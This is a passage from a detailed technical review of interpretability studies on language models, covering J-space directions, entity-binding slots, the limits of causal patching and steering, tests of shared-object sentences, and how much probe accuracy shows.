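$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying this matrix by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "Spanish" to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to say "Spanish" now or later. The J-space consists of positively weighted sums of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25.

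The method selects directions for their effect on words, so the J-space is expected to influence what the model says. The researchers therefore tested whether other directions for the same concepts would work as well. They derived a vector for each concept from the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that concept, and split this vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 6–7% of the vector's variance. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced its choice with another item using one of the two parts. With both parts scaled to the same strength, the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, the effect of the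 remainder fell to zero.

#### Information the model uses but does not report

The closest case to blindsight in the study concerns line lengths. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of the number of characters so that it knows where to break each line. The researchers gave the model 11 such passages. When it simply continued the text, it broke the lines at about the right column, but almost no numbers appeared in the J-space. Replacing any J-space number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties did not change where the model broke the line.

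When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers did appear in the J-space. In one passage the model answered "46", and the same replacement changed its answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model can therefore use the count to break lines without the J-space, and it brings the count into the J-space when a question requires it. Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-break case with blindsight, because the information affects behaviour but is not in the format the model reports from.

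#### The same information, used for some questions only

Another experiment is closer to the slot results, because the information is readable in every condition but affects only some answers. The researchers showed the model eight passages, each in one language, and swapped the J-space directions for that language and another at the tokens of the question. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model said a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

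After the swap, however, the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, so reading the activations alone would have given no reason to expect the swap to affect the first two tasks and not the others.

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic". But they partly define the term by this result, and they write that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. The distinction is therefore a way to classify tasks after an experiment, but it does not yet explain why some tasks need the J-space and others don't.

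#### How reportable information reaches the answer

This may be partly because more of the network can read these directions. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

The researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations while it processed a user's message, then asked it to identify the inserted thought. They also identified the attention heads that pass J-space content from one position to another. Switching off the top 1% of these heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, whereas switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower it. So a concept can be present at an earlier position and still go unreported if the heads that would carry it to the answer are switched off.

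This may explain why the copy on Bob's tokens doesn't affect the answer to "Is anyone tall?" The heads used to answer this question may read the current-entity directions and not the prior-entity ones. Neither study traced the heads involved in the slot experiments, so this is a guess.

#### How far the parallel goes

Gurnee and colleagues also see the parallel, and treat the two slots as another case in which a model holds the same information in different formats and can report it from only one. Their view isn't independent, because Bogdan and Lindsey are among Gurnee's co-authors.

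The two divisions don't match exactly. The prior-entity slot contributes to explicit answers about order and conflict, so it is not entirely cut off from report. Judging conflicts by an instruction in the prompt is also hard to call automatic. The J-space can hold more than one item per position. In lists of unrelated words, one or two of the words so far typically ranked high at a single layer, and about six did across all the layers where the J-space is active.

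The Jacobian lens also can't show who a trait belongs to. It ranks separate words, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it misses how the model binds them together. If "tall" and "cool" both appeared at Bob's full stop, the lens would not show which described Alice.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses from outside researchers, who found the J-space results important but disagreed on how to interpret them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory that inspired the study, see close similarities to how the human brain makes information available for report. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors are less sure. They note that broad influence on later computation differs from the theory's broadcast to a set of separate modules, and the study did not show that the model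 has such modules.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test drawn from research on blindsight, and Gurnee's team ran a version of it. The model read a passage that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and was then told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in early J-space layers had almost no effect on the model's ability to name France when told to, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. So even a representation in the J-space can matter much more for one instruction than for another.

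Researchers could test the link between the two studies by splitting the prior-entity and current-entity vectors the way Gurnee and colleagues split their concept vectors. If the parallel holds, less of the prior-entity vector than of the current-entity vector should lie in the J-space, and adding the missing J-space part at Bob's tokens should make the model answer that someone is tall. If the two vectors have similar J-space parts, the limit on the prior-entity slot must have a different cause.

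## What patching and steering can and cannot prove about use

Patching Bob's tokens didn't change the answer to "Is anyone tall?", so Bogdan and Lindsey concluded that the model doesn't use the copy of Alice's trait at those tokens for this question. Steering with prior-entity directions made the model report a conflict, so they concluded that it does use the copy to compare neighbours. Both conclusions go slightly beyond what was measured. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an intervention shows how a particular change affects the output on the tested prompts, but not that the changed part is the mechanism behind the behaviour. A null result doesn't rule out use either, because the model may have another source for the same information.

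### Why a null result can hide a usable copy

Let $a$ be 1 if Alice's token marks her as tall and 0 if it doesn't, and define $b$ the same way for the copy on Bob's token. A model could answer "Is anyone tall?" from these two numbers in several ways. An OR reader answers yes if either number is 1. A weighted reader is an attention head that can read both tokens but gives Alice's a score 4 higher than Bob's. The softmax turns this gap into weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the head outputs $0.98a + 0.02b$, and the model answers yes if the result is above 0.5. A third reader can't use the copy and outputs $a$.

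| State of the two tokens | OR reader | Weighted reader | Reader that can't use the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark Alice as tall | yes | yes (1.00) | yes (1) |
| Copy erased, original intact | yes | yes (0.98) | yes (1) |
| Original erased, copy intact | yes | no (0.02) | no (0) |
| Attention to the original blocked, copy intact | yes | yes (1.00) | no (0) |

Erasing the copy changes none of the three readers' answers, so this experiment alone can't distinguish them. The trait-presence test in the slot study is more informative because its patch left "tall" on Bob's tokens only, as in the third row. An OR reader would have output "yes" there, so the null result rules out a simple OR. But the other two readers differ by only 0.02 in this row, so the test can't show whether the model is unable to use the copy or just doesn't use it while it has a better source.

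How serious this is depends on what the attention head matches. The weighted reader matches Alice's description and then reads her trait, so her own token gets most of the attention even when she is funny. If the head instead matched "tall", Alice's token would not match in the target list, and a readable copy would face little competition for attention. The null result would then be much stronger evidence that the copy is unusable. Bogdan and Lindsey did not trace the heads, so either is possible. In the test where the model had to name the tall character, the original stayed in place, so it would get more attention than the copy in either case.

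### Self-repair

A component can also look unimportant because later components compensate when it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer's output led another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect when single attention heads were removed on ordinary training text, although the repair was imperfect and noisy.

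A newer explanation is that the compensating parts were active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons in steps, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to its full opposite ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict:

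$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 52 had a reliably negative $\gamma_r$. They call these components counterweights because they oppose the main neurons' signal in proportion to its strength. The tested components were chosen because they write words related to truth, so the share may differ elsewhere. Suppose the main neuron adds 4 to the correct answer's logit and a counterweight subtracts 1.5. Removing the neuron also removes the opposition, so the logit falls by only 2.5. The experiment therefore understates the neuron's importance, even though no backup has switched on.

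Counterweights could also reduce the effect of adding "tall" to Bob's tokens. But they would have to cancel the patch almost exactly to bring the effect close to zero, and self-repair is usually partial. A more plausible explanation for the slot study's null results is that the model relies more on the original tokens.

### The missing experiment

An experiment that blocks attention to the original tokens would separate the last two readers in the table. The model would process Alice's and Bob's sentences normally, so that the copy forms on Bob's tokens, but no later token could attend to Alice's sentence. The researchers would then ask the model whether anyone is tall and compare runs in which Bob's tokens come from a list with a tall Alice and from one with a funny Alice. If "Yes" is more likely with the tall Alice, the model can use the copy but normally relies on the original. If nothing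 changes, the copy is probably unusable for this question, provided the model can still answer "Who came after Alice?" under the same block. That answer should come from Bob's tokens, so it would show that the block left the copy intact.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, ran the closest existing version, on Qwen3-8B. A typical prompt says that Einstein is the speaker's friend and then asks for the friend's name. When they stopped the answer position from attending to "Einstein", the model almost always gave a wrong name or no name, so the other tokens generally did not supply the correct one. With that attention still blocked, adding "a physicist" after the name made the model answer correctly much more often, though most of its answers were still wrong. Adding a false description or "a human" hardly helped.

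He and colleagues conclude that a closely associated description can store the name. They argue that the model couldn't have guessed the name, because "a physicist" also fits Newton. But a model that guesses a famous physicist may well output "Einstein", and guessing would also explain why false and vague descriptions don't help. Running the same prompts with a neutral word in place of the name would show how often the model guesses correctly.

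They block attention to the name by setting its weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves every other weight unchanged. In the slot experiment, this would prevent attention from moving to irrelevant tokens, but the weighted reader would output only $0.02b$, so the experiment could again miss a readable copy. Blocking before the softmax would redistribute the attention, which could allow the copy to be read but could also strengthen unrelated tokens. The slot experiment should therefore use both methods.

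Two other gaps limit what the slot study's null results show. All the interventions used Qwen3-32B, so other models may use the copies differently. The interventions also used short lists that named each trait in one word, whereas the probes read traits that long descriptions only implied. A copy might be more useful for an implied trait, because reconstructing a trait from four sentences is harder than finding a single word again. Earlier patching results on sentiment also suggest this, because full stops mattered more when irrelevant text separated them from the question.

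### How a patch can open a dormant pathway

An effect is also weaker evidence of use if the intervention activates something that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units are $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. The third unit determines the output. The first unit also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second, which they call dormant, could affect the output but is always zero.

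Now patch only the component along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The hidden states differ by (4,0,4), and the component of this difference along $v$ is (2,2,0). The patched state is

$$(1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1),$$

and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the answer one would get by patching the third unit, although $v$ doesn't involve that unit. The difference in the first unit has switched on the second.

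Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence about Mary and John in which John hands something to someone, and the right answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it from another prompt produces that prompt's answer. In one MLP layer, patching along the learned direction reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire hidden activation increased it by 8%. They then split the direction into a part that the layer's output matrix cancels and a part that it passes on. Patching along the second part alone reduced the difference by only 13.5%, so most of the effect depended on patching both parts together.

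Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for such cases. They argue that natural activations usually vary in some directions that the next matrix cancels, so this check can also reject a faithful direction. They apply the check to the third unit of the small network and calculate that the part that passes through the matrix moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

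That calculation depends on scaling, because Wu and colleagues use the passed-on part at its reduced length, whereas the original method patches along its line with a unit vector. With a unit vector, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the check, but so does $v$, because the passed-on parts of both directions lie along the same line, (0,2,1). The check therefore can't separate the faithful direction from the supposedly illusory one in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the small example, since rotating the hidden units swaps the directions' roles. The GPT-2 check is more informative because that layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

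Wu and colleagues also object that the learned direction changed GPT-2's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference as a measure because several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without changing the answer on its own. Even if this is right, the two sides still disagree about whether a direction is used when the rest of the same layer normally cancels its effect. The direction is used if "used" means only that changing it changes the output as predicted, but a claim about the model's normal computation needs a comparison with what happens when the whole layer changes naturally.

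Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose making this comparison standard practice. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction. If the GPT-2 effects add in this way, the rest of the MLP layer contributes about −55%.

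Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to training that rewards the largest possible effect. In one Qwen model, a learned direction in the last state before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When they trained DAS to match the natural effect instead, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. The slot study avoids this particular problem because it patched whole vectors and steered with averages, not with directions trained for their effect.

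### States that ordinary text does not produce

Even an untrained intervention can push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) showed that several common methods do this. Some of the resulting differences are harmless, but others can activate pathways that normal inputs do not. The paper gives no general way to tell which differences would undermine a given claim.

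In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to test how easily interventions find them. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, DAS readily found the planted pathways. In the three versions where individual neurons left their normal range, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on them. Measuring the distance between a patched vector and natural ones did not help identify these cases, because successes through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

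Planted pathways show what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious.

Bogdan and Lindsey's patches could produce unusual states in a different way. Each patched vector came from a real run, but the combination was unnatural because Alice's tokens described her as funny while Bob's marked the previous character as tall. Their steering also added a false trait at every layer. The steering shows that the model can compute a conflict from prior-entity information, but not that it detects real conflicts this way, because the lists contained none. A direct test would start with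 an uncool Alice followed by a cool Bob, remove the "previous character is uncool" direction at "cool", and check whether the model stops reporting the conflict. Comparing the steering effect with the difference between lists with and without a real conflict would also show whether the effect's size is natural.

### When one direction is not enough

A one-dimensional steering experiment can also fail because the information occupies several directions. If two coordinates of one vector both mark Alice as tall and a reader computes their OR, the experiment must remove both to change the answer. A higher-rank intervention, which changes several directions at once, would succeed here.

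Removing more directions doesn't always produce a more selective effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two models that both interpret and generate images. Removing one direction associated with image generation harmed text-only spatial reasoning more than logic. Probes could also read spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing a single direction there, or any larger subspace the researchers tested, did not have a similarly selective effect. The single direction they removed from this pathway overlapped with the main components of the activations, so removing it caused broad damage.

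The slot study's patching results don't have this weakness, since a patch moves every direction at once. The weakness does apply to the steering result in the footnote about reciting the list, where steering along prior-entity directions had no effect.

### Controls for a claim of use

Four controls would make a claim about use more credible:

- Random directions of equal size show how much any disturbance of that strength changes the answer. Bogdan and Lindsey report none for the conflict test. Equal length can be too easy a standard, because a random direction may remove much less of the activation than a real one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also matched how much their random directions removed in the model Chameleon-7B. The real direction harmed spatial reasoning 15.2 percentage points more than logic, while the matched random ones showed no such gap (−1.9 points on average).
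- Steering with both signs should produce opposite effects. This control exposed the problem with current-entity steering in the conflict test.
- A positive control at the same site shows that the intervention could have detected an effect. Patching Bob's tokens did change the answer to "Who came after Alice?", but that was a different prompt and needed Alice's name, not her trait. A closer control would keep the list and patch from the trait-presence test and ask whether the person before Bob is tall. Liu and Chen's positive control shows why this matters. Their check caught 80–94% of the successes that relied on planted pathways when single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neurons was unusual. Its null results on unmodified models therefore say little about unusual combinations.
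- A predicted answer, stated in advance, is hard to produce by accident. General damage could raise "yes" in a yes-or-no question, but it is unlikely to favour "David" over the other names in a list of six.

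## Behavioural evidence: sentences that put two bindings on one word

In the character lists, a model doesn't need the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens, because Alice's own tokens still contain the original. Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that seem to remove this option, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." No token before "food" can record that Alice prepares food, so the model apparently has to connect food with both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming at that one word.

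Most of the models tested often misread these sentences. We would expect this if a model can't store two usable bindings at one position. But the sentences' unusual grammar could also cause the errors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### The shared-object test

The test asked four questions about each of 100 pairs of sentences like these, for a total of 400 prompts. The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "Alice is the one who prepares", so the next token had to be the object. They took one answer per prompt at temperature zero, where the model outputs its most probable token. If this token was neither of the two objects, they discarded the trial instead of counting it as an error. Every model in the results gave a valid answer to at least 79% of the prompts. The researchers left out Llama-3.1-8B because most of its answers were invalid.

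Two controls tested the same facts. In the separated control, each fact has its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). In the object-first control, the object comes before the names ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob."), so the model can store "food, prepared" at "Alice" and "food, consumed" at "Bob".

The separated version should be easier if attention favours the object word whose vector matches the most words in the question. In the separated version, for "Alice prepares", the "food" in Alice's own sentence matches both words, each "drinks" matches one, and the other "food" matches neither. In the shared version, the vectors for "food" and "drinks" each contain information about both names and both verbs, so the two objects tie, and only a record of which name goes with which verb can break the tie.

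The paper shows the accuracies in a bar chart without exact numbers. Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in the results, scored barely above the chance level of 50%. Guessing on 400 independent questions would usually give a score between 45% and 55%, so this model may have learned nothing useful from the shared sentences. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also regularly made errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and stronger models did better than weaker ones from the same family. The comparison doesn't include models later than those two.

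In the separated control, most models were almost perfect. They also did much better in the object-first control than on the shared sentences, which rules out a general inability to answer such questions.

### What a score of 75% means

Bogdan and Lindsey warn that a score of up to 75% is no evidence of success. Suppose a model stores only the nearer fact at each object word: "Bob consumes food" and "Alice consumes drinks". It knows the answers to two of the four questions. If it guesses on the other two, its expected accuracy is

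$$\frac{1 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12}{4} = 75\%.$$

The same two stored facts can produce other scores, depending on what the model does when it has no exact match. It might answer with whatever it has stored for the named person. Or it might work out the missing answers by elimination, using the rule that each person prepares one thing and consumes the other.

| Question | Correct answer | Guesses if unsure | Follows the name | Uses elimination |
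|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice prepares | food | guess | drinks | food |
| Bob consumes | food | food | food | food |
| Bob prepares | drinks | guess | food | drinks |
| Alice consumes | drinks | drinks | drinks | drinks |
| Expected accuracy | | 75% | 50% | 100% |

The model may therefore have stored something even if it scores near chance, and it may score perfectly without storing two facts per word. Elimination seems unlikely in an immediate answer, since the text never says that each person does one thing with each object, but the balanced design makes it possible.

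A model can even reach 75% without storing any pairs of names and verbs. Let $n$ be how strongly a name favours "food" over "drinks", let $v$ be the same for a verb, and suppose the model adds the two. To answer all four questions correctly, it would need

$$n_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{prepares}} > 0, \qquad n_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{consumes}} > 0,$$

$$n_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{prepares}} < 0, \qquad n_{\text{Alice}} + v_{\text{consumes}} < 0.$$

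Each line adds up to the same total, which can't be both positive and negative. However, three of the conditions can hold together, and a model that meets those three would always get the same question wrong. The paper does report consistently lower accuracy on one of the four questions. This is only a hint, because a general preference for some answers could have a similar effect.

The discarded trials make the 75% mark even less reliable. A model with the minimum of 316 valid answers could score 82% even if it could answer only two questions per text and guessed on the others. If all 84 of its invalid answers fell on those other questions, it would get 200 answers right on the questions it could answer and about 58 by guessing. Reporting scores that count invalid answers as errors, alongside the published scores, would show whether this matters for any of the models.

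### How a model could succeed

Bogdan and Lindsey propose three mechanisms that could explain the success of the recent models, whose internals they did not examine.

A model could compress each subject and verb into a joint vector whose direction isn't just the sum of the directions for the two words. The word "food" could then carry the vectors for "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" without losing the pairing. This needs many directions, since 20 names and 20 verbs make 400 possible pairs, compared with 40 separate words. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that binding ID vectors could be a basis for joint vectors, because they read Feng and Steinhardt's work as showing that the verb changes the vector that links "Alice" to "food".

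Matched slots would need fewer directions: 80 for two slots and 40 words. The model could put "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot at "food" and "Bob" and "consumes" in another, and infer from the shared slot which words belong together. The current-entity and prior-entity slots have a similar form, but the patching experiments found no sign that Qwen3-32B retrieves a name by matching it with a trait in the prior-entity slot.

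The model could also avoid the problem by storing the facts at neighbouring tokens, for example "Alice prepares" at "food" and "Bob consumes" at the full stop, so that each position holds only one binding.

Bogdan and Lindsey don't list a further possibility, that the vector at the first "prepares" could record both that Alice is the one preparing and that this is the first sentence. "Food" would then need only a label for the first sentence. To answer the question, the model would look up "Alice prepares", get the label, and use it to find the object. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, argue more generally that a token that comes before a value can still hold an address, which a later token links to that value. If a model can do both lookups before it answers, the sentences don't force two bindings onto one word.

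Each mechanism predicts a different response to interventions made after the model has processed the text:

| Mechanism | What "food" carries | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint vectors | One direction per subject–verb pair | Exchanging the pair directions between "food" and "drinks" reverses the answers, but exchanging directions for names alone does not |
| Matched slots | Names and verbs in separate slots | Exchanging only the names between the slots, at both object words, reverses the answers |
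| Neighbouring tokens | One of the two pairs | Blocking attention to the full stops removes one fact per sentence and leaves the other |
| Two lookups | A label for the sentence | Exchanging the vectors at the verbs changes the answers |

These experiments need access to a model's activations, so outside researchers would have to run them on an open-weight model. That model would also have to pass the test, because researchers can't study how a model succeeds by using one that fails.

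A model can avoid the problem by writing out its reasoning. According to Bogdan and Lindsey, reasoning models often rewrite the text as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food," which is the separated control that most models handle almost perfectly. The test therefore concerns answers that a model gives immediately. For the closed models, it also relies on the provider adding no hidden reasoning before the answer, and the paper reports no check of this.

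### Right node raising

Linguists call the construction in these sentences right node raising. Two parallel parts of a sentence share the material to their right, as "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" share "food". Kimura's *Movement and Islands in Right Node Raising* gives the example "Bill bought, and Mary sold, a book about mathematics" and describes a long-standing dispute over whether the shared phrase moves out of both clauses. Some linguists think instead that speakers leave out the first copy of the phrase, or that the two parts share one phrase from the start. Part of the difficulty is that "Mary sold", without its object, isn't a complete phrase in most theories of grammar. *Segregatory Coordination and Ellipsis in Text Generation* describes joining such incomplete pieces as a problem for most syntactic theories.

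A model might fail because it misreads the sentence, even if it can hold two bindings at "food". "Alice prepares" can mean that Alice is getting ready, in which case "Bob consumes food" is complete by itself and Alice has nothing to do with the food. A model that reads the sentence this way can answer only the two questions about consuming. If it guesses on the others, it scores 75%, which is also the score that the one-binding explanation predicts. Some of the paper's examples make this misreading easier because they have a comma after "prepares" and none after "consumes".

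The controls don't rule this out, because both change the grammar as well as the number of bindings per word. The separated sentences share no object, and the object-first sentences share one in a more ordinary way, since "prepared by Alice" and "consumed by Bob" are complete phrases.

Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009), in *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation*, tested grammatical parsers on about 700 sentences in which related words can be arbitrarily far apart. Right node raising can also create this kind of link. The parsers' accuracy ranged from 25% to 59%. They were very different from current language models, so the result is only weak evidence about how those models handle such sentences.

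Sentences with "respectively" provide closer evidence. Cui, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What does the Failure to Reason with "Respectively" in Zero/Few-Shot Settings*, gave models sentences such as "Emiliano Zapata and Gerhart Münch died in Morelos and Michoacán, respectively" and asked whether a second sentence followed from the first or contradicted it. The models had trained on general collections of such problems, but not on these sentences.

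The best model scored 68.5% overall. It accepted every correct pairing but rejected only 77.8% of wrong ones, such as "Emiliano Zapata died in Michoacán". The other five versions Cui and colleagues tested rejected 32% to 55%. Without the word "respectively", the best model's overall score fell to 43.7%.

In these sentences, each person and each place has its own word, so a model can keep the pairs at separate positions. The models confused the pairs anyway, which means such errors can arise without a shortage of room at one position.

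The rarity of "respectively" is a plausible cause of the problem. The word ranks 13,606th among 18,089 words in a large corpus of British English, and in most of the training examples that Cui and colleagues checked, it had little to do with the answer. After they trained the best model on 16 example sentences, each with eight follow-up sentences, it reached 100% on new sentences with "respectively". If the model had lacked the capacity to represent the pairs, these 128 training items would probably not have helped so much.

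The model's learning was fairly narrow, though. After the same number of example sentences, a model trained on follow-ups that named only one person and one place was 58% accurate on follow-ups with one person and two places, and 75% accurate on those with two people and one place. The models were also small by current standards, so the study doesn't show how the models in the shared-object test would handle "respectively".

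Bogdan and Lindsey call their task trivial for a human but report no human data. People do not always agree even on "respectively". In 76 sentences that Cui and colleagues collected from dictionaries and a writing blog, annotators chose the expected label for 93.4% of the inferences that should follow and 90% of those that should not. Some of the expected labels were wrong, so these figures partly reflect the researchers' errors. A human baseline for the shared-object sentences would be easy to collect and would show how much of the difficulty comes from the wording.

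Asking the failing models to rewrite the text as four separate sentences would also help. A model that goes through the text in order can take the object from whichever sentence it is rewriting, without first matching a name and verb to an object, though it still needs to recognise that Alice and Bob share "food". If the same models rewrite the text correctly but fail the immediate questions, misreading is unlikely to explain the failures. Bogdan and Lindsey's remark about reasoning models suggests that some would pass, but they give no figures and don't name the models.

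Verbs that need an object, such as "makes", would rule out the reading in which Alice is just getting ready. Researchers could also train a failing model on a few hundred shared-object sentences and test it with new names, verbs and objects. Rapid improvement would be evidence against a fixed limit on what one position can hold, although the model might have learned to spread the facts over neighbouring tokens. Continued failure would be harder to interpret, because the training might have been too short or too narrow.

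### Limits on recalling many bindings

Models also lose track of facts when a text contains too many of them. This can't explain the shared-object result, because the separated control contains the same four facts and most models answered it almost perfectly. But the limits on longer texts are easy to mistake for limits on a single position.

Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models lists that assign a task to each of $K$ entities and then asked for the task of one entity picked at random. They measured $K_{50}$, the number of entities at which recall falls halfway from its level for a single entity to chance. Across 11 models with at most 3 billion parameters, this number grew with the number of parameters $N$ as

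$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}.$$

Doubling the size of a model would therefore multiply $K_{50}$ by about 1.8. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. The 11 models come from only four families, and the 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25. Ravulapalli and Chadha found the relation after seeing the data, so it still needs a test on new models. A twelfth model never dropped to the halfway point, even with 64 entities.

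A coarser measurement on larger models gave less regular results. The Pythia models reached the halfway point at 3 to 6 entities, with no steady increase from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Factors other than size therefore matter, but the results don't show which differences in training or architecture are responsible.

In these lists, every entity and every task has its own tokens. A model could recall dozens of bindings with only one per position, or fail on a long list even if each position could hold several. Recall alone also can't show whether the information is missing. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a model that retains a binding with probability $s$, finds it with probability $a$ if it is there, and otherwise guesses with probability $b$ of being right:

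$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a.$$

Chance in their task is 4%, so recall of 52% means that $sa = 0.5$. The model may have lost half of the bindings and found all the rest, or kept them all and found half.

Their analysis of individual errors gives some evidence that the models have trouble finding the right information. In seven models, an entity's place in the list predicted errors better than chance, and adding the overlap between the entities' vectors barely improved the prediction. However, these vectors came from different token positions, so the result is little evidence about crowding within one vector.

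Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models on texts that keep replacing the same facts. Each text updated the values of 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", between 3 and 400 times each, in mixed order. The model then had to report the latest value for every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values the same category had held shortly before the latest one. As the number of updates grew, the wrong answers came from further back, and eventually the models also produced values that had never appeared in the text.

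Psychologists use the term proactive interference when older information gets in the way of recalling newer information. The effect usually levels off in people, but the models' accuracy kept falling. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped only slightly. Larger models resisted the interference better, but the length of text a model could accept made no significant difference.

Wang and Sun kept the number of categories and updates in the input fixed and varied only how many categories the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two categories to under 5% with 46. Input length therefore can't explain the drop. But the model also had to write a longer answer, so the drop may partly reflect the difficulty of producing many values in one reply.

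Here too, every update has its own tokens, so the latest value is still available, but the model has to select it over hundreds of earlier positions that also match the category. Neither kind of study therefore measures how many bindings one position can hold. Measuring that requires keeping the number of facts the same and changing only how many of them share a word. The shared-object test does this, except that it also changes the grammar.

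## Why a probe can read information that the model does not use

High probe accuracy shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, but the model may not use it. The probe may have learned to compute the property itself, or it may read another property that tends to occur with the target property. The information may be a by-product of training that no later computation needs. Later layers may also get the property from other directions or positions, as Qwen3-32B seems to do when it answers "Is anyone tall?" without the copy in the prior-entity slot.

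Researchers worked out most of these explanations between 2019 and 2021, on models much smaller than today's. Another explanation is geometric. A probe that has to cancel noise may use weights that point in a different direction from the property it reads.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own training. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they created a control task in which they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these random labels, so a probe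 can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

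The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the large MLP can also memorise nearly all the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random labels.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe that memorises.

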